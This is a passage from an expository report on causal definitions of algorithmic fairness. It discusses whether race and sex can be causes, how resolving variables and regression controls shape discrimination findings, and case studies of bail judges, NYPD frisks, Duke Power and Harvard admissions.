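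| Would commit misconduct | 100 of 200 (50%) | 200 of 400 (50%) |
| All | 820 of 1,000 (82%) | 680 of 1,000 (68%) |

Weighted by how common each kind of defendant is, the two differences average 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7 points. Half of the 14-point gap therefore remains when we compare defendants with the same Y.

In the New York data, 4.2 of the 6.8 points remained by the most conservative estimate. About 87% of judges treated white and Black defendants with the same Y differently. Adjusting for criminal history, type of crime and similar facts reduced the 4.2 points by 0.7. Arnold and colleagues left these adjustments out of their main estimate because a criminal record may reflect discriminatory policing. The estimate depends on cases being assigned to judges as good as randomly, on judges affecting misconduct only through release, and on the extrapolation being accurate.

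This is strong evidence, but only that the decisions violate separation, because it compares decisions between groups at the same value of Y. The random assignment of judges supplied the missing labels but not a causal graph, so Theorem 1 still applies. Even a judge who followed R\* exactly would usually violate separation.

Arnold and colleagues deliberately count both prejudice and such statistical discrimination. To separate the two, they had to model judges' preferences and their skill at predicting misconduct, and they found evidence of both kinds of discrimination. They later adapted the method to algorithms in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, where the auditor must again estimate facts about people whose outcomes nobody observed.

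### The argument that race and sex cannot be varied alone

None of these experiments changes anyone's race or sex. Some scholars think this is more than a practical limitation, and that the arrows leaving A have no clear meaning. The statistician Paul Holland argued in 1986 for the principle of "no causation without manipulation":

1. The effect of a cause on a unit, such as a person, is the difference between what happens with the cause and what would have happened to the same unit without it.
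2. A cause must therefore be something that could, at least in principle, be a treatment in an experiment.
3. A person of a different sex or race would no longer be the same unit.
4. Race and sex are therefore not causes.

On this view, "She did well on the exam because she is a woman" means only that women did better on the exam than men.

Many writers on causation reject the second premise. Judea Pearl holds that we can explain the tides by the moon even though we can't move it. Mossé and colleagues add an example from the philosopher Naftali Weinberger. Researchers aren't allowed to force people to smoke, but they can infer that smoking is harmful by comparing smokers with otherwise similar non-smokers. I find this a convincing reply to Holland, but for race it leaves open who counts as "otherwise similar".

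That is where a deeper objection begins. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that the model of race as a treatment is wrong for reasons other than manipulability. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, apply the criticism to causal graphs. Mossé and colleagues, who reject the conclusion, set out the argument like this:

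1. A person suffers direct racial discrimination only if others treat that person worse because of race.
2. Race can be a cause in a causal model only if it is modular, meaning that one can intervene on it separately from the other variables.
3. Race is socially constructed out of some of those other variables, so it is not modular.
4. Causal models therefore cannot represent racial discrimination.

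The third premise depends on the difference between causing something and being part of what it is. August is one of the months that make up summer in the northern hemisphere, not a cause of summer. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann use Catholicism as their main example. Suppose a graph has an arrow from being Catholic to attending Sunday Mass, and we intervene so that all Catholics attend Saturday services at a synagogue instead. By the rules of causal graphs, the variable "Catholic" stays the same and keeps its other effects, even though Catholicism without Mass would be a different religion.

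They say the same of the arrow from sex to department choice in the Berkeley graph. They argue that in our society, how people associate each sex with mathematics is part of what it means to be a man or a woman. If equal numbers of men and women applied to mathematics departments, sex would mean something different, and we would have no reason to expect its "direct effect" on admission to stay the same.

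The social meaning of a category matters to an auditor because it helps determine whether treating people differently by that category is discrimination. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann imagine an admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. This is irrational and unkind, but it isn't the kind of wrong that discrimination law addresses, because nothing else in society depends on earlobes. If people with attached earlobes were also steered away from mathematics, rejecting them would be a different kind of act. A calculation of the direct effect sets such influences aside, even though they are part of what makes the direct effect discriminatory.

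The objection is stronger against imagined changes to a whole society than against small experiments. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that an experimenter could tell a decision-maker that a candidate is a Catholic who rejects the pope's infallibility and observe the decision. One such candidate does not change what Catholicism is. Sending a few thousand résumés does not change what a name means either, though Kohler-Hausmann worries that flooding a city's job market with applications from people named Jamal might.

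Even in a single case, people can disagree about what to hold fixed. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the US Supreme Court considered an employer who had fired a man for being gay. The majority called this sex discrimination because the employer would not have fired a woman who was attracted to men. The dissenters replied that the employer would also have fired a woman who was attracted to women. Both sides imagined changing the employee's sex, but the majority held fixed his attraction to men, while the dissenters held fixed his being gay.

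### Perceptions, bundles and remaining gaps

One response, proposed by Greiner and Rubin in 2011, is to treat the perception of race as the cause. The units are then decision-makers, and the treatment is a signal that leads them to perceive an applicant as Black or white. *Inferential challenges when assessing racial/ethnic health disparities in environmental research* gives a medical example, in which experimenters randomise the race of fictitious patients and compare clinicians' diagnoses.

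Treating perceived race as the cause makes sense of résumé experiments, and Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) describe this as the predominant view among researchers on causal inference. They also warn that if courts equate the effect of perceived race with discrimination, such studies could establish or discredit legal claims. Mossé and colleagues object that perceived race is no easier to isolate than race, because once a reader perceives an applicant as Black, the university and home town on the résumé may also look different.

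Sen and Wasow (2016) instead treat race as a "bundle of sticks", with elements such as skin colour, name and neighbourhood that an experimenter can vary one at a time. Mossé and colleagues develop this into a formal proposal, comparing race to the colour red. If a bird pecks at anything red, we can say that it pecks at an object because the object is red, even though nobody can make an object red without giving it a particular shade. Red goes in one model, and shades such as crimson and scarlet go in a more detailed one, so neither model contains a variable together with its own parts.

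This works only if the different ways of changing the higher-level variable have about the same effect. Suppose that replacing Greg with Jamal on a résumé cut callbacks by a third, but replacing Harvard with Howard, a historically Black university, cut them by a tenth. Race would then have no single effect on callbacks, only an average effect that depends on how someone chose to weight the two changes. Mossé and colleagues concede that this choice is partly a value judgement, and that it remains open whether race has consistent enough effects across settings.

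Researchers often regress an outcome on race while adjusting for childhood socioeconomic status. In *On the causal interpretation of race in regressions*, VanderWeele and Robinson (2014) interpret the coefficient for race without relying on interventions on race. They argue that, under suitable conditions, it is the inequality that would remain if every racial group had the same distribution of childhood socioeconomic status.

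The bank's invented population from the beginning of this report illustrates this if we replace clean and blemished credit files with well-off and poor childhoods. People with the same childhood then repay at the same rate in both groups, so the coefficient for race is zero. If there are no hidden common causes, equalising childhoods between the groups would close the 16-point gap in repayment.

VanderWeele and Robinson also discuss a stronger reading, in which the effect of race is the joint effect of skin colour, parents' appearance, genetic background and cultural context. This reading requires treating all of these as things one could change, and controlling for everything that confounds them. Their *Rejoinder* to critics emphasises the more modest aim of interpreting such regressions without imagining interventions that alter race itself. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann doubt that asking about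 an equalised world can show whether a practice discriminates in this one. I think they are right, but an estimate of what equalising childhoods would achieve is still useful to a government.

### What becomes of the arrows leaving A

If Holland is right, no arrow leaves A, so no directed path leads from A to any predictor. Every predictor is then free of unresolved discrimination, and Theorem 1 is false because the answer is the same for every predictor. Definition 1 would be useless, since satisfying it would not make a predictor fair.

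If the paths start at a perceived signal, the definition works again for decisions that people make after perceiving it. But the arrow from race to wealth in World I then represents a long series of earlier perceptions by teachers, employers and lenders that affected wealth, and changing the name on a loan application today doesn't test the effects of any of them.

If race is a bundle, A becomes several variables, and a path can start at any of them. Whether a score exhibits unresolved discrimination can then depend on what the bundle includes. Suppose a score uses an applicant's neighbourhood, which people accept as a resolving variable. If neighbourhood is an effect of race, it blocks the path from race to the score. But if it is part of race, a path starts at neighbourhood itself and nothing blocks it, so the score exhibits unresolved discrimination.

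Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's argument raises a similar difficulty for World I. If wealth is part of what race is, a lender who scores people by wealth is already acting on race. The example of religion and volunteering also fails, because helping a religious charity may be part of belonging to the religion, and then an arrow between them in either direction is wrong. The example of the course and the test is safer, since passing an employer's aptitude test is hardly part of what race or sex is.

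The main point of the impossibility result does not require race to be a cause. In both worlds of the original proof, 88% of group 1 and 12% of group −1 have Y = 1. Setting X1 to 1 for everyone would close this gap in World I and leave it unchanged in World II. This intervention changes nobody's race, yet no observational criterion can determine whether it would close the gap.

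## Choosing which influences are acceptable

An auditor who knows the whole causal graph still has to decide which variables are resolving. *Measuring Disparate Impact in Human and Machine Decisions*, by Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, illustrates how much this choice matters with a small model of the Duke Power Company, whose diploma rule the US Supreme Court held illegal in 1971.

In the model, the company promotes only employees with a high school diploma. Their chance of promotion rises with experience, from 0 for the newest employee to 1 for the longest-serving, and experience is unrelated to race. Suppose race influences schooling, so that 30% of Black employees and 70% of white employees have a diploma. The company then promotes 15% of its Black employees and 35% of its white employees.

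Among employees with the same experience and the same diploma status, promotion rates do not differ by race. Among employees with the same experience, whatever their schooling, the average difference is 20 percentage points. (In general, it is half the correlation between race and having a diploma, which is 0.4 here.)

The only directed path from race (A) to promotion (R) goes through the diploma. Promotions therefore exhibit unresolved discrimination unless the diploma is a resolving variable. The records, the graph and the company's rule are the same in either case.

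Corbett-Davies and Goel note that the same gap would have been legal if the job had really required a diploma. Adding job performance to the graph might show that people with diplomas do the job slightly better, but it would not show whether that advantage justifies a rule that excludes 70% of Black employees.

Kilbertus describes labelling variables as a deliberate judgement and warns that treating only A's direct influence as discriminatory is itself a strong normative claim. At Berkeley, for example, accepting department choice as resolving would excuse a department whose hostility had kept women away.

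### Two ways to choose the wrong controls

Courts and researchers often make this judgement when they choose the controls in a regression, the variables they hold constant while comparing groups. *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2018) describes two opposite errors. Omitted-variable bias arises when the analyst leaves out a legitimate factor that differs between groups. If loan officers consider payment history but the data do not include it, a fair bank can appear to discriminate. Included-variable bias, a term from the legal scholar Ian Ayres, arises when the analyst controls for a factor that is itself a source of the discrimination. For instance, holding the diploma constant at Duke Power hides the effect of the diploma rule.

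Identifying which error an analyst has made requires first deciding which factors are legitimate. Postcodes can reveal race where neighbourhoods are segregated, but they may also contain information that a lender has good reason to use. People who disagree about whether using postcodes is legitimate will therefore disagree about whether a regression should include them.

The choice of acceptable influences can change the result a great deal. Jung and colleagues examined 2.2 million pedestrian stops by New York police between 2008 and 2011. Officers may frisk someone they have stopped if they believe the person has a weapon. Officers frisked 44% of the white people they stopped, 57% of the Black people and 58% of the Hispanic people. The table gives the odds of a frisk relative to those for white people.

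| What the comparison holds constant | Black people | Hispanic people |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | about 1.7 | about 1.7 |
| Nearly everything recorded before the frisk | about 1.2 | about 1.2 |
| Estimated risk of having a weapon | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Estimated risk and location | 2.0 | 1.6 |

To estimate risk, Jung and colleagues used earlier frisks to predict the probability of finding a weapon on each person, given everything on record, including race. This is an estimate of R\*, with Y = 1 if the person has a weapon. The white people officers stopped were more likely to have a weapon (2.7%, against 1.5% of Black people and 1.7% of Hispanic people), so holding risk constant makes the disparity larger. Holding all the recorded facts constant makes the disparity smaller, because some of them, such as "furtive movements", are correlated with race but are poor predictors of weapons.

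Officers may also have noticed things they did not record, so Jung and colleagues considered a hidden factor that could triple both the odds of a frisk and the odds of finding a weapon. They still found a disparity for both groups.

In simulated stops where race played no direct part in the decision to frisk, a regression with all the controls correctly showed no direct influence of race. But the odds of a frisk were 1.6 times higher for Black people and 1.7 times higher for Hispanic people than for white people of equal risk, because the simulated officers, like the real ones, relied on facts that had little to do with weapons.

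Adjusting for risk still involves a value judgement, because it treats the probability of finding a weapon as the only acceptable justification for a frisk. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that a police force might defend extra frisks in some neighbourhoods as a deterrent, so they also controlled for location. The method also cannot detect unresolved discrimination in an optimal predictor. An officer who frisked everyone whose R\* exceeded a fixed level would treat people of equal risk equally, whatever paths led from race to the recorded facts.

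### The personal rating at Harvard

In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard*, Arcidiacono and Card disagreed partly about whether to control for the personal rating that Harvard's admissions officers gave each applicant for qualities such as character, leadership and self-confidence. Arcidiacono, the plaintiff's expert, left the rating out of his main model because race might affect it. Card, Harvard's expert, included it because it contained information about applicants that the other variables missed.

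Both models used six years of applications to predict admission from race, grades, test scores, family background and many other variables. The U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts (2019) found both defensible, but identified five important differences and chose between them.

| Modelling choice | Arcidiacono | Card | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal rating | left out | included | considered both |
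| Recruited athletes, children of alumni or staff, and applicants on a list kept by the dean | left out | included | included |
| Parents' occupation, intended career and whether staff interviewed the applicant | left out | included | included |
| Admissions years | combined | separate | separate |
| Effect of race may differ for disadvantaged applicants | yes | no | yes |

In Arcidiacono's model, Asian American applicants faced a statistically significant penalty relative to white applicants. In Card's model the penalty was slight and not statistically significant, and in some years Asian Americans had a small advantage. The model with the judge's choices gave an average penalty of well under one percentage point with or without the personal rating, but the penalty was statistically significant only without it.

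The personal rating accounted for only part of the disagreement. Arcidiacono and Kinsler, who both worked for the plaintiff, estimate that controlling for it reduces the penalty against Asian Americans by less than half. They also estimate that without the penalty, the admission rate for Asian Americans would be 19% higher in relative terms, which would be about one percentage point if the rate were 5%.

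The experts disagreed partly about a causal question, whether race influenced the personal rating. Among applicants in the top tenth for grades and test scores, 22.2% of Asian Americans and 29.6% of white applicants received a strong personal rating. Arcidiacono held nearly all the recorded variables constant and estimated that the average Asian American applicant had a 17.8% chance of a strong rating, but would have had a 21.6% chance if race had played no part. Harvard offered no competing model of the ratings, and the judge accepted that the association between race and the rating was statistically significant.

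The judge did not accept that the gap in personal ratings between white and Asian American applicants was entirely due to race. Admissions officers testified that they had not used race in the personal rating, and Arcidiacono's model lacked information about applicants' essays. Among applicants with the same strong academic rating, 43% of white applicants and 37% of Asian Americans had very strong letters of recommendation.

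In Arcidiacono's models, Asian Americans also received better academic and extracurricular ratings than their records predicted. Arcidiacono attributed this to strengths missing from the data. Missing information could also explain part of the gap in personal ratings.

The judge concluded that unconscious bias among officers might have slightly lowered Asian Americans' personal ratings, but that most of the gap more likely came from letters and other inputs that race had affected, or from real differences between applicants. The judge ruled for Harvard, noting that the plaintiff had not produced the file of a single Asian American applicant whom an unfairly low personal rating had kept out (Harvard Magazine, *Full Report*, 2019).

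The letters also raised the normative question of whether Harvard was responsible for any racial bias in them. If teachers describe Asian American students less favourably because of their race, the graph contains the path A → letters → rating → R. The judge counted race as a direct cause only if its influence arose inside Harvard's admissions process, and held that Harvard's officers were not responsible for the effects of the letters. This ruling treats the letters as a resolving variable (Definition 1). The next table shows how labelling a variable as resolving determines which causal questions an auditor has to answer.

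| Resolving variable | A → letters → rating → R | A → rating → R | What the auditor must find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | unblocked | unblocked | whether race influences the letters or the rating |
| Letters | blocked | unblocked | whether officers rate applicants differently because of race |
| Personal rating | blocked | blocked | nothing more about the letters or the rating |

According to the judge, Card's decision to include the rating implied that race had no significant influence on it. Card did not take the position in the last row, that such an influence would be acceptable.

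The judge's treatment of the letters is understandable, since admissions officers cannot easily tell which letters are biased. But Harvard chose how much weight to give them, and a biased letter can lead to an applicant's rejection just as a biased rating can.

In 2023 the US Supreme Court ruled, as Jung and colleagues summarise it, that universities may not explicitly consider race in admissions. The justices did not have to decide who was right about the personal rating. Harvard acknowledged that race affected a different score, the overall rating, in which the university gave some minority applicants an advantage to admit a diverse class. The district court had accepted this influence in 2019, and the Supreme Court rejected it, although the admissions records and the path from race to the overall rating had not changed.

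### Who should decide

One answer is to leave the choice to the law. In American disparate-impact cases, an employer must justify the challenged practice as a business necessity. Even if it does, the plaintiff can still win by showing that another workable practice would disadvantage the group less. This procedure makes the employer, who usually knows the most about the practice, defend it in public.

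The federal disparate-impact doctrine covers only certain fields, such as employment and housing, and in April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give its enforcement low priority. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *When Machines Discriminate* (2026) argues that the order misunderstands the law. An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so workers can still sue their employers. In *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage*, Kim and Eisler (2026) reject the common view that existing civil rights law cannot keep up with algorithmic decisions.

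Even where the law applies, the business necessity standard does not always make clear which influences are acceptable. Jung and colleagues point out that almost every variable carries at least a little information about a person's qualifications, so a test that required only some relevance would accept nearly any variable. Comparing alternatives may help. *The Arity of Disparity* argues that a neglected requirement in fair-lending law, to consider less discriminatory alternatives, can help lenders balance equal outcomes against equally valid scores.

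Domain experts could also decide which influences are acceptable, because they know what a variable measures and how it came about. But experienced people can still misjudge which facts matter. New York police officers cited furtive movements as a reason for stopping people, though these movements hardly helped to predict whether someone had a weapon. Experts may also know which facts are relevant without having settled whether it is fair to use them. A language teacher can confirm that a test measures a skill the job requires, but that doesn't settle whether an employer should reject people whose schools taught them badly.

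People affected by a decision have a claim to be heard because they bear its consequences. *Causal Humility* points out that they may also know about informal practices that are missing from administrative records. Kilbertus describes surveys in which Grgić-Hlača and colleagues asked people which features they considered fair to use in predicting reoffending, and examined how the answers related to respondents' backgrounds and experiences.

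Such surveys can show a court what the public would accept, but affected people often have opposing interests. At Harvard, an advantage for some applicants left fewer places for others. A majority might also approve of a feature that harms only a minority. *Causal Humility* recommends involving experts, lawyers and affected people and recording which pathways the analysis treats as permissible. These steps make the choice easier to challenge, but they do not determine whose view should prevail.

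Corbett-Davies and Goel favour an approach that does not require anyone to label paths. The decision-maker estimates each person's risk as accurately as possible, using race or sex where this helps, and applies the same threshold to everyone. They argue that, with a suitable threshold, this maximises a natural measure of welfare for all groups.

Forbidding unresolved influences can, by contrast, leave every group worse off. The invented bank from earlier has 2,000 applicants, whose optimal scores are 0.9 for a clean credit file and 0.5 for a missed payment. If race influences credit files and nobody accepts the file as a resolving variable, the bank must ignore both race and the file, so everyone gets the same score, 0.74. If the bank needs 80% of borrowers to repay to break even, it will lend to nobody. With the files, it could have lent to 1,200 people, including 400 from the group with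 more missed payments.

*Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) proves a more general result for several causal definitions, including counterfactual and path-specific fairness. In almost every population, for any college admissions policy that satisfies one of these definitions, there is an alternative that everyone who values both academic preparation and diversity would prefer. This is a serious objection to using causal criteria as decision rules, but a weaker objection to using them to investigate where a disparity comes from.

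Judging decisions by their consequences also requires value judgements, beginning with what to predict. Corbett-Davies and Goel warn that police often arrest Black people at higher rates than white people for the same minor offences, such as drug use. A score that predicts arrests accurately can therefore overstate how likely Black defendants are to offend. Corbett-Davies and Goel also accept that a single threshold is not always best, since different lending standards for different groups might improve the distribution of wealth in the long run. The joint distribution alone cannot show whether this would happen, because changing the standards is an intervention.
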